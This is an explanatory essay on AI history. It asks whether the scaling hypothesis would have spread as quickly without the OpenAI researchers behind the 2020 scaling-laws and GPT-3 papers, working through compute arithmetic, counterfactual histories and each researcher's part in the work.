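# Whether the scaling hypothesis would have spread as fast without its OpenAI originators

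## The question and the background it needs

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making simple neural networks much larger, with more data and more computing power, is enough or nearly enough for general intelligence. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, published two papers that became closely tied to it. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured how language models improve as they grow. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" presented GPT-3, a language model ten times the size of any earlier one of its type. Several of the researchers soon left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, and within a few years the AI industry was spending heavily on ever larger models. This small group seems to have changed the course of the field, though that depends on how long others would have taken to do the same thing without them.

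Google would have been the obvious place for GPT-3 to appear. GPT-3 is a Transformer, a network design introduced in June 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the design, and all eight authors had done the work at Google. Google also had far more computing hardware than OpenAI. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated in an email to Elon Musk that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs (the chips on which most laboratories train neural networks). OpenAI had 600, and Sutskever wanted 5,000. OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal fight with Musk. The exact figure deserves little trust, because Sutskever was guessing about a rival and asking for money for hardware. But the estimated gap is more than a hundredfold, so Google would probably have been ahead even if his guess was far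 too high.

OpenAI was nevertheless first, with GPT-3 in May 2020. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later led work on large language models at Google, had feared that Google would win. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast interview, he recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Luan learned why that model had not appeared only when he was at Google. Researchers there used credits to buy chips according to supply and demand, and anyone planning a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience that Google underinvested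 after the Transformer paper and did not take it seriously enough, and that OpenAI "ran with it". Both men were speaking after scaling had succeeded, which made the missed chance easier to recognise.

These facts allow two opposite readings. If Google had the inventors, the chips and someone who wanted a trillion parameters, and still did not build the model, then OpenAI must have had something rare. But others had so many of the ingredients that another laboratory might well have built it soon anyway. Both readings depend on how far GPT-3 went beyond what already existed, and explaining that requires some technical vocabulary.

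### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the pieces the program cuts text into. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones are split into fragments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

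The probabilities come from a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the numbers the network multiplies by, and training adjusts them. For each piece of real text, the computer runs the network, compares the probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The model's score, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a probability of one in two would have a loss of 0.69.

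This training, called pretraining, needs no human labelling because the text itself contains the answers, so a laboratory can use a large part of the public web. Before GPT-3, the usual next step was fine-tuning, a second round of training on examples of one task. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that fine-tuning typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, they gave it an instruction or some worked examples (typically 10 to 100) in its input text, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. If one pretrained model can serve for many tasks, a very expensive pretraining run becomes easier to justify.

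The Transformer made such runs practical. Before 2017 the leading language networks were recurrent: they processed a text one position at a time, and each step needed the result of the step before. Extra chips could not shorten that chain. Vaswani and colleagues replaced it with a mechanism called attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols:

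Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In GPT-3 and similar models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, since otherwise the model could see the token it is supposed to predict. During training, the model processes every position in the text at once, in a few large table multiplications. GPUs do this kind of work fast, and a laboratory can spread one run over many of them, although the inventors needed only eight GPUs and three and a half days to train their larger model.

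### Size, data and compute

Researchers describe a training run by its number of parameters (N), its number of training tokens (D) and its training compute (C), which is the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. A simple rule connects them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule by counting operations. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The count leaves out part of the arithmetic of attention, usually less than 10% of the total for the models that Brown and colleagues compared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the rule.

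GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, because they start from the less rounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do that many. Three years earlier, the larger model in the Transformer paper took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, so GPT-3 used almost 14,000 times as much compute.

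T5, which Google published in October 2019, is a closer comparison. Its largest version had 11 billion parameters and processed a trillion tokens in training, but it used only half its parameters on each token, so the 6 in the rule becomes a 3 and the total comes to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Seven months before GPT-3 came out, then, Google had published a model trained with about a tenth as much compute. The gap in parameters is wider, at 11 billion against 175 billion.

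Parameter counts are even more misleading for sparse models (mixtures of experts), in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. GPT-3 is dense, meaning it uses all of its parameters on every token. For this reason, Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how the technology spread, defines a "GPT-3-like model" partly by compute. His definition requires a dense next-token predictor trained with at least 10²³ FLOP and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws.

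A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that links loss to parameters, data or training compute. It matters for budgets because the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal model is the one whose size and data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The 2020 measurements favoured using extra compute mainly for larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, supported using a greater share of it for more data.

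### Chronology, 2017 to 2022

Brown and colleagues supply the rounded parameter counts for the models before GPT-3.

- June 2017: Google researchers publish the Transformer.
- June 2018: OpenAI releases the first GPT, with 100 million parameters.
- October 2018: Google publishes BERT, with 300 million.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion.
- March 2019: OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, announces a "capped-profit" company within it.
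- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- September 2019: the chipmaker Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM, with 8 billion parameters.
- October 2019: Google publishes T5, with 11 billion.
- January 2020: OpenAI publishes the scaling-laws paper.
- February 2020: Microsoft announces Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3, with 175 billion.
- 2021: former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
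- December 2021: DeepMind presents Gopher, with 280 billion parameters.
- March 2022: DeepMind presents Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and far more data.
- April 2022: Google presents PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.
- May 2022: Meta releases OPT-175B, its counterpart to GPT-3.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

Four companies together increased model size from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about twenty months. OpenAI then increased it tenfold in three months. Model size was therefore already growing at several companies, and the question is why OpenAI's jump was so large and why the others followed so quickly.

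### Three imagined histories

The speed-up from a cause is how much earlier an event happened than it would have without that cause. The originators here are the OpenAI staff behind the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 who later founded Anthropic. To estimate the speed-up, we have to decide what to remove from history, because "without the originators" could mean without their papers, without the people themselves, or without OpenAI as a whole.

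In the no-papers case, OpenAI does the same work but withholds both 2020 papers. It still has the model and its confidence in scale, but its rivals lack the measurements and the demonstration. How long they would then have taken to catch up depends on leaks, departing staff and multiple discovery, in which two or more parties reach the same result independently. The delay could differ between rivals. In case studies summarised in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier found that access to compute was the main obstacle to GPT-3-like models in general. At Google and DeepMind, the obstacle seemed to be a lack of insight into how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with scale. OpenAI's silence would presumably have delayed those two more than a firm that was short of chips anyway.

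The no-group case keeps OpenAI but removes the originators from its staff. Sutskever would still have been there, and the July 2017 email that OpenAI released already called for hardware spending to grow exponentially every year. OpenAI might have built a very large model on that conviction alone, or it might have hesitated without measurements to justify the cost. The case also has to specify where the originators worked instead, because a history in which they spend those years at Google is quite different from one in which they stay in universities.

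Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-2 and no recipient for Microsoft's $1 billion investment, but Microsoft would still have had its motives for investing. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes a message in which Kevin Scott, the company's technology chief, said he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Scott sent it on 12 June 2019, according to Windows Report's *Email reveals Microsoft was mighty worried about Google gaining ground in AI*, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership on 22 July. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent the money on its own models, or made no such investment for years, since Scott thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

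Removing OpenAI altogether would delay the spread of the scaling hypothesis more than removing only part of it only if the people and the money vanished along with the organisation. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, as Brin told the audience at Stanford eCorner, and might otherwise have stayed there, alongside the Transformer's inventors and with a much larger stock of chips.

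## Three things that could spread: a measurement, a belief and a decision to spend

The scaling hypothesis could have "spread" in three senses. People may have learned a measurement, that loss falls along a predictable curve as models grow. They may have come to believe that the curve leads to general intelligence. Or their organisations may have begun to pay for much larger training runs. People can believe in scale without having the authority to approve that spending. Even with Sutskever and the Transformer's inventors in one building, Google would have needed somebody to approve a very expensive run. OpenAI's work could have brought each of the three forward by a different amount, so each needs its own estimate.

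### What a scaling law covers

Most scaling laws are power laws:

error ≈ a × mᵏ

Here m is the amount of training data (or the number of parameters, or the compute), and researchers fit a and k to their measurements. Because k is negative, the error falls as m grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, measured at Baidu, the Chinese search company. For translation, the team roughly doubled the amount of German-English training data at each step and looked for the model size that did best with that amount. The exponent k came out at about −0.128, which means the error fell regularly but slowly. At that rate, doubling the data removes about 8.5% of the errors, and halving the errors takes about 225 times as much data. Earlier theory had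 mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 four times as much data would halve them.

A scaling law is easy to refute. If a larger model's loss lands well off the line within the range where the law is supposed to hold, the law is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own curves to flatten eventually, so that alone would not refute their law. Human text is partly unpredictable, and no model can reach a loss of zero.

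The 2026 essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a model's size to a telescope's aperture and the length of its training to the exposure time. Increasing either one resolves finer detail, and the scaling law describes how they trade off. But the law covers only how sharp the image is, not what an astronomer will find in it. Kaplan and colleagues left that question open in 2020, when they wrote that researchers still had to check whether lower loss brings better performance on useful language tasks. They added that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as steady economic growth does not reveal the inventions behind it.

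### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is an answer to the question the curves leave open. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, set out two versions of it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the months after GPT-3 came out. In the strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales, such as attention, they can simply train larger and larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

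For language, the argument is based on what a model must learn to lower its loss. It first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together, and each step makes its predictions much better. The remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Guessing the pronoun at random, instead of always getting it right, adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss (measured with base-2 logarithms and averaged over letters instead of tokens). People predicting text reach about 0.7 bits per character. To match them, a model would have to know that ice cream does not melt in a freezer and that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. On this view, a model that predicts as well as a person must understand what a person understands.

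Branwen had long doubted this argument, though it was hard to fault. The necessary text might not exist, the networks might have to be absurdly large, or they might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its loss stayed on the predicted curve while it learned new tasks from a few examples.

The weak version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, is that general intelligence will need very large networks, but researchers will have to invent the parts one by one, roughly like the specialised regions of a brain, and scale up each part once it works. DeepMind did not publish this view as its own, but Branwen inferred it, largely from the kind of systems the laboratory built. The view is compatible with heavy spending, and DeepMind was willing to put a lot of compute into its game-playing systems, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, once it had a design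 that scaled.

The clearest evidence against the strong version would be a long series of larger runs, with enough varied data, that brought no new abilities. Loss approaching the human level while the models still could not reason would be nearly as damaging. A single plain network that acquired the whole range of human abilities without separately invented parts would count against the weak version. GPT-3 was some evidence that this could happen, but far from a demonstration, since it covered only text and did many things badly.

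In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" and "strong" differently from Branwen. Their weak hypothesis is just the scaling law, that test loss falls as a power of compute. Their strong hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the law testable but uninteresting by itself, and the claim about abilities untestable as it stands, because its supporters do not predict which abilities will appear or when. This complaint has some merit, since Branwen noted in December 2020 that almost no researcher would go on record about what a trillion-parameter model would be able to do. Still, the verdict seems too strict for Branwen's version. Years of spending on larger models without any gain in ability would surely refute it, even though no single missing ability could.

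### The Bitter Lesson and the Big Blob of Compute

Two people had made related claims before GPT-3. The more public claim came from Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation eventually beat methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says built-in knowledge always helps at first, then holds progress back as computation gets cheaper.

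In the essay, Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, but he gives no formula and recommends no particular network. To refute him, someone would need to find an important field in which hand-built expertise stayed ahead for decades while computation became far cheaper. A few years of success would not be enough, because he expects expertise to help in the short term.

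Dario Amodei, who guided the work on OpenAI's scaling-laws paper and now runs Anthropic, wrote an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", around 2017. He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*) and again in 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Its central claim is that clever techniques matter little and a handful of factors matter a great deal. Amodei spoke of seven factors both times, but the lists differ, and the 2023 list has eight because he counted five core factors as four.

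| Factor | 2023 account | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, with a broad distribution |
| Length of training | No | Yes |
| A suitable training objective | Yes | Yes |
| A design that respects symmetries in the data | Yes | No |
| Numerical stability | Yes | Yes, as the last two factors |
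| One that Amodei had forgotten | Yes | No |

The dates do not quite match either. In 2023 Amodei placed the memo just before or just after the Transformer paper of June 2017. In 2026 Amodei again dated it to 2017 but said the first GPT had just come out, and OpenAI did not release that model until June 2018. The discrepancies are small for a memory that old, and the two accounts agree on the main idea. But the discrepancies make the memo weak evidence of who thought of what first, particularly as Amodei had shown it to only a few people and had still not published it in 2023.

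The memo is also hard to refute because its conditions are broad. In 2023 Patel asked whether it gave too little credit to inventions such as the Transformer. Amodei replied that older recurrent networks had cut the model off from distant text, so the Transformer had only removed an obstacle to the flow of compute. Almost any successful invention could be described that way. Asked what would explain a much bigger model that was no better than its predecessor, whatever the architecture, Amodei said he would blame the objective of predicting the next word. The objective is one of the memo's own factors, so a failure of language models would not refute the memo. Refuting it would require a failure under several different objectives, with every factor in place.

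In 2026 Amodei called the memo's hypothesis basically the same as Sutton's. The two overlap a good deal, but Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop trying to build in, whereas Amodei in 2023 remembered them as something a design has to respect. Sutton does accept that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few invariances, so this difference may be small. Amodei and Sutton seem to differ far more over what to do now. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, paraphrased his objection to large language models as being that the industry is "scaling the wrong thing", because a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-made practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Patel was not certain that Sutton would put it this way. If the paraphrase is roughly right, a researcher can cite *The Bitter Lesson* with approval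 without endorsing GPT-3.

### Having one without the others

A translation team can spend a big share of its budget on a larger model with no opinion about general intelligence. Its managers might see from the curves that the model will make fewer mistakes and expect customers to notice. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reasoned similarly. They presented more data and computation as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, and they wanted to know what would improve products most. Branwen, guessing as an outsider, explained Google's GShard, a very large sparse model, as something the company expected to use in Google Translate. If a product can justify a giant model, building one does not by itself show that a company had accepted the scaling hypothesis.

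Someone can also accept every point on the curves and still doubt that they lead to understanding. The pronoun example supports either view. Branwen values tiny improvements in loss because he thinks only understanding can produce them. A sceptic can answer that if understanding is worth less than 0.02 bits per character, training barely rewards it, and the average loss can keep improving for a long time as the model learns other things. Amodei similarly suggested that scaling might fail because the few tokens that matter for difficult programming could get lost among all the rest. He told Patel in 2026 that the odds of success had seemed about even in 2019.

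A laboratory may also believe in scaling but be unable to pay for it. Branwen placed OpenAI close to this position before 2019 because it had no patron like Google, and he saw its creation of a company that could accept investment as a way to finance the belief. A university group with the same belief could not have raised money this way, and would have left no large model for historians to find. Lack of money is now a less convincing explanation for why a leading laboratory might not scale up. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judges from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But a laboratory that believes in scaling may still limit its spending. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports Amodei's warning that a company that bought computers based on a growth forecast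 could go bankrupt if the forecast was off by a single year.

In Branwen's view, Google in 2020 had the opposite combination, with plenty of hardware and money but too little conviction. This is called a hardware overhang, when the computers for a much larger model exist and are affordable but nobody has used them for it. Branwen put the computing cost of GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, which would be a huge bet for a university department but a minor expense for Google. A company can also spend out of fear of a competitor, since its executives need only believe that the rival might be right. This may have happened at Microsoft after Scott's worried email about Google.

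### How to tell whether each has spread

The natural evidence that the measurement spread is papers in which other groups fit their own curves or use published ones to choose the size of a model. Baidu's paper came out more than two years before OpenAI's, so it cannot be an example of spread from OpenAI. The Baidu group found that data should grow faster than model size, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it should grow more slowly. A laboratory that enlarged its models much faster than its data after January 2020 was therefore probably following OpenAI's figures or copying GPT-3 directly, which would produce the same pattern. Papers can lag behind the spread, because a company can use scaling curves privately for a year or more before it publishes any, if it publishes them at all.

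Belief is harder to date. Surveys help only if they cover the right claim, because a researcher may expect loss to keep falling and still think that general intelligence needs new ideas. Statements made after a result are weaker evidence than those made before it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Branwen recalled that within half a year of GPT-3, researchers were hurrying to explain that they had expected its results all along. Private letters and memos from before 2020 are better evidence, although someone asking for more computers may exaggerate their confidence. The best evidence would be a dated forecast of a particular ability at a particular size, but there were very few.

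Decisions to spend leave the clearest evidence. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's study of the growth of computing in AI, notes that new algorithms and data are difficult to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". Total budgets are an imprecise measure, because a company such as Google also buys chips for search and advertising. Individual training runs are more informative if one compares their compute, or compares dense models only with dense models. But a finished run comes some time after the decision, because the company first has to order the chips, prepare the data and train the model.

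In 2020 Branwen proposed a test of this kind, which was to watch whether organisations outside a small circle began to train large dense models. By late October, five months after GPT-3, Branwen knew of no new dense model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. By May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, yet Branwen still called scaling "a minority paradigm" among researchers. That was the impression of a committed advocate, who may have overestimated the opposition. Still, spending plausibly spread faster than belief, because a few executives can approve a training run even when most researchers disagree.

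## The 2020 scaling-laws paper, GPT-3 and the people behind them

OpenAI's best language model in June 2018, the first GPT, took a month to train on a single machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI put the total compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Less than two years later, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

The first GPT was a Transformer that OpenAI pretrained on a few thousand books and then fine-tuned for one task at a time. It beat the best earlier result on 12 of the 15 measures OpenAI listed. Two other findings mattered more for later work. The model did better on the tasks as it got better at predicting text, and it could already attempt some of them without fine-tuning, usually badly. OpenAI listed "Scaling the approach" first under future work, since it had used only one machine and 5 GB of text and could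 use much more of both. The accompanying paper had four authors, with Alec Radford as the lead and Sutskever last. None of the four helped to found Anthropic, so the line of models that led to GPT-3 did not begin with the originators.

Meanwhile, Dario Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train well-known systems, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes their study, known as "AI and Compute", at length. In OpenAI's published figures, training compute grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez thought this growth could continue for several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.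 They also wrote that in many fields more compute seemed to lead "predictably to better performance", but they gave no formula for this relationship.

Their figures also show that OpenAI had no lead in scale in 2018. Google's neural translation system had taken about 79 petaflop/s-days to train, some eighty times as much as the first GPT.

### Measuring the curves

Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling formula for language models in January 2020. They trained Transformers on text from 20.3 million web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points, and measured the loss on pages they had held back. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2, and the training data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The team also varied the number and width of the layers, the length of text a model could process at once, and the batch size, the number of tokens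 processed before each parameter update.

Any one of parameters, data and compute can hold back the other two. A large model with too little text, for example, starts to memorise it and stops improving on new text. To isolate the effect of size, the team gave models of many sizes the full dataset and trained them until they had almost stopped improving. To isolate the effect of data, it trained one model design on larger and larger slices of the text. For compute, it looked for the model size that did best at each budget. The loss L followed three power laws, for parameters, data and compute in turn:

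L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is in petaflop/s-days here, and its law assumes the best model size and small batches. N leaves out the parameters that only convert tokens into numbers, because the curve became less clean when the team counted them. The large constants depend on how the program cuts text into tokens, and they have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much a laboratory gains from growth. With an exponent of 0.076, a model a hundred times larger has this fraction of the original loss:

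100^−0.076 ≈ 0.70

| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling | Loss after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 of the original | 0.70 of the original |
| Data | 0.095 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Because the loss is a logarithm, a 30% cut is a larger gain than it may sound. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30, which means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%. For 150 billion parameters, it gives a loss of 1.62, or a probability of about 20%. The hundredfold increase in parameters thus roughly doubles the probability of the right token, assuming the curve holds that far beyond the largest model the team had trained.

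The layout of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. The loss on Wikipedia and on books also fell in step with the loss on the web pages, the only text the models had trained on. These may have been the most encouraging results for rivals, because they implied that a laboratory with a reasonable Transformer, a lot of text and a lot of chips could get most of the benefit without years of refining the design.

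Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain their curves, so they found it hard to say when the curves could be trusted. They also acknowledged that the fits were poor for the smallest amounts of data.

### Dividing a budget

Laboratories could also use the curves to decide how to divide their compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore make its model about five times as large and train it on about twice as much text.

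Large models learn more from each token. At the time, researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving, say to within 2% of the lowest loss it could reach. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped when it was still 10% above its own lowest loss, would reach the same result with 65% less compute. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. For two years this was the best published guide to planning a large training run, until DeepMind corrected it in 2022 in favour of much more data.

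They also worked out where their laws would have to fail. If a laboratory follows the paper's advice, its data grows so slowly that the data law soon allows less improvement than the compute law predicts. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the team warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had used over a third of that compute.

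### How OpenAI built GPT-3

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 but is much larger. It has 96 layers and can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. In alternate layers, each token attends only to nearby tokens, which reduces computation but leaves the model dense. Brown and colleagues trained it on part of a cluster of Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft provided.

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team started with 45 terabytes of it, used a classifier to favour pages that resembled better sources, removed near-duplicates and kept 570 gigabytes. It then added books, Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked pages. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered archive. A bug in the filtering left some passages from the test sets in the training data. The team could not afford to retrain the model, so it estimated the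 effect and marked or dropped the results that looked suspect.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each processed 300 billion tokens, so they differed in little except size. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the seven smaller models together took only about a seventh as much compute as the largest. Including them let the team study the effect of scale.

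The scaling-laws paper clearly shaped these choices. Brown and colleagues cited it as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with 355 million. But they did not follow the advice all the way. Kaplan's group had fitted a formula for the best model size:

N ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

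"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives an optimal size of about 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's training compute of 3,600 petaflop/s-days, or about 300 billion if large batches waste half of that compute. GPT-3 was smaller than either estimate, with 175 billion parameters.

### What GPT-3 could do

Brown and colleagues tested each model with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit in its context window (few-shot). They compared the scores with those of the best earlier systems, nearly all of which had been fine-tuned for the task.

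| Test | Task | Best earlier score | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | Answer questions of fact | 45.5% | 14.4% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | Answer questions that need detailed knowledge | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| StoryCloze | Choose the right ending of a story | 91.8% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
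| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation | 85.6% | 78.9% | 79.3% |

GPT-3 set records on only two of these six tests. It also struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did badly on some reading comprehension tests. Surprisingly, it came close to specialised systems on several of these tasks without being trained for any of them. GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic, use a made-up word correctly after seeing one definition, and write short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human-written ones.

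The benefit of GPT-3's larger size is clearest on LAMBADA. When the team put worked examples before the questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 10%, while the smallest model's fell by almost 20%, apparently because the examples only interfered with its predictions. On most tasks, larger models benefited more from examples. The scaling laws covered only loss and had not predicted this.

The prediction about loss held up well over a long extrapolation. GPT-3 extended the compute curve by two more orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law, though elsewhere in the paper they acknowledged a possible slight bend.

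### What was new

Learning curves predate OpenAI's work, and Kaplan and colleagues cited power laws for data from as early as 2001, as well as the work at Baidu. Their curves covered a much wider range, about six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. The curves were also unusually precise. Repeating a run from a different random start changed the loss by only about 0.02, so a departure from the curve would have been easy to notice. Kaplan and colleagues also combined the separate curves into equations that predicted the loss for any combination of model size and data, which a laboratory could use to plan a run before paying for it.

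Before GPT-3, nobody had paid to test such a prediction on this scale. A 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology puts the project's cost at tens of millions of dollars, while Branwen estimated about $5 million. Both may be right if the higher figure includes failed runs, salaries and smaller models. OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60% of all its compute for the project, which would have left the company with little to fall back on if the scaling trend had not held.

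The two papers probably affected rivals differently for this reason. A manager at another company could read the scaling-laws paper in January 2020 and reasonably doubt that a curve ending at 1.5 billion parameters justified a model a hundred times larger. After the GPT-3 paper came out in May, nobody had to take that on trust. OpenAI had taken the main risk, and others could follow at much lower risk, using the design, data mixture and training settings described in the paper. If the originators sped up other laboratories, they probably did so mainly through GPT-3, and the scaling-laws paper mattered largely because it helped OpenAI decide to build that model.

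### Who did the work

In a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei mentioned seven cofounders. They are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann, another early member of the company, is often called a cofounder too. Four of the seven (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) are among the scaling-laws paper's ten authors. Five, or six with Mann, are among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. Most of each paper's authors, then, did not found Anthropic.

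But authors do not contribute equally, and Brown and colleagues published an unusually detailed statement of who did what.

| Work on GPT-3 | Later founders of Anthropic (including Mann) | Colleagues who did not found it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and leading the research | Dario Amodei | |
| Predicting that a giant model would keep improving | Kaplan, McCandlish | |
| Running the pretraining experiments | Brown, Dario Amodei, Mann | Nick Ryder |
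| Building the large models and training infrastructure | Brown, Mann, Dario Amodei | Ryder, Prafulla Dhariwal, Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu |
| First showing that language models can learn from examples in their input | | Radford |
| Early code for splitting a model over many chips | | Rewon Child, Mark Chen |
| Fast GPU code | | Scott Gray |
| Preparing OpenAI's clusters for the largest models | | Benjamin Chess, Clemens Winter, Eric Sigler, Christopher Hesse, Mateusz Litwin, Christopher Berner |
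| Early advocacy of scaling | | Sutskever |

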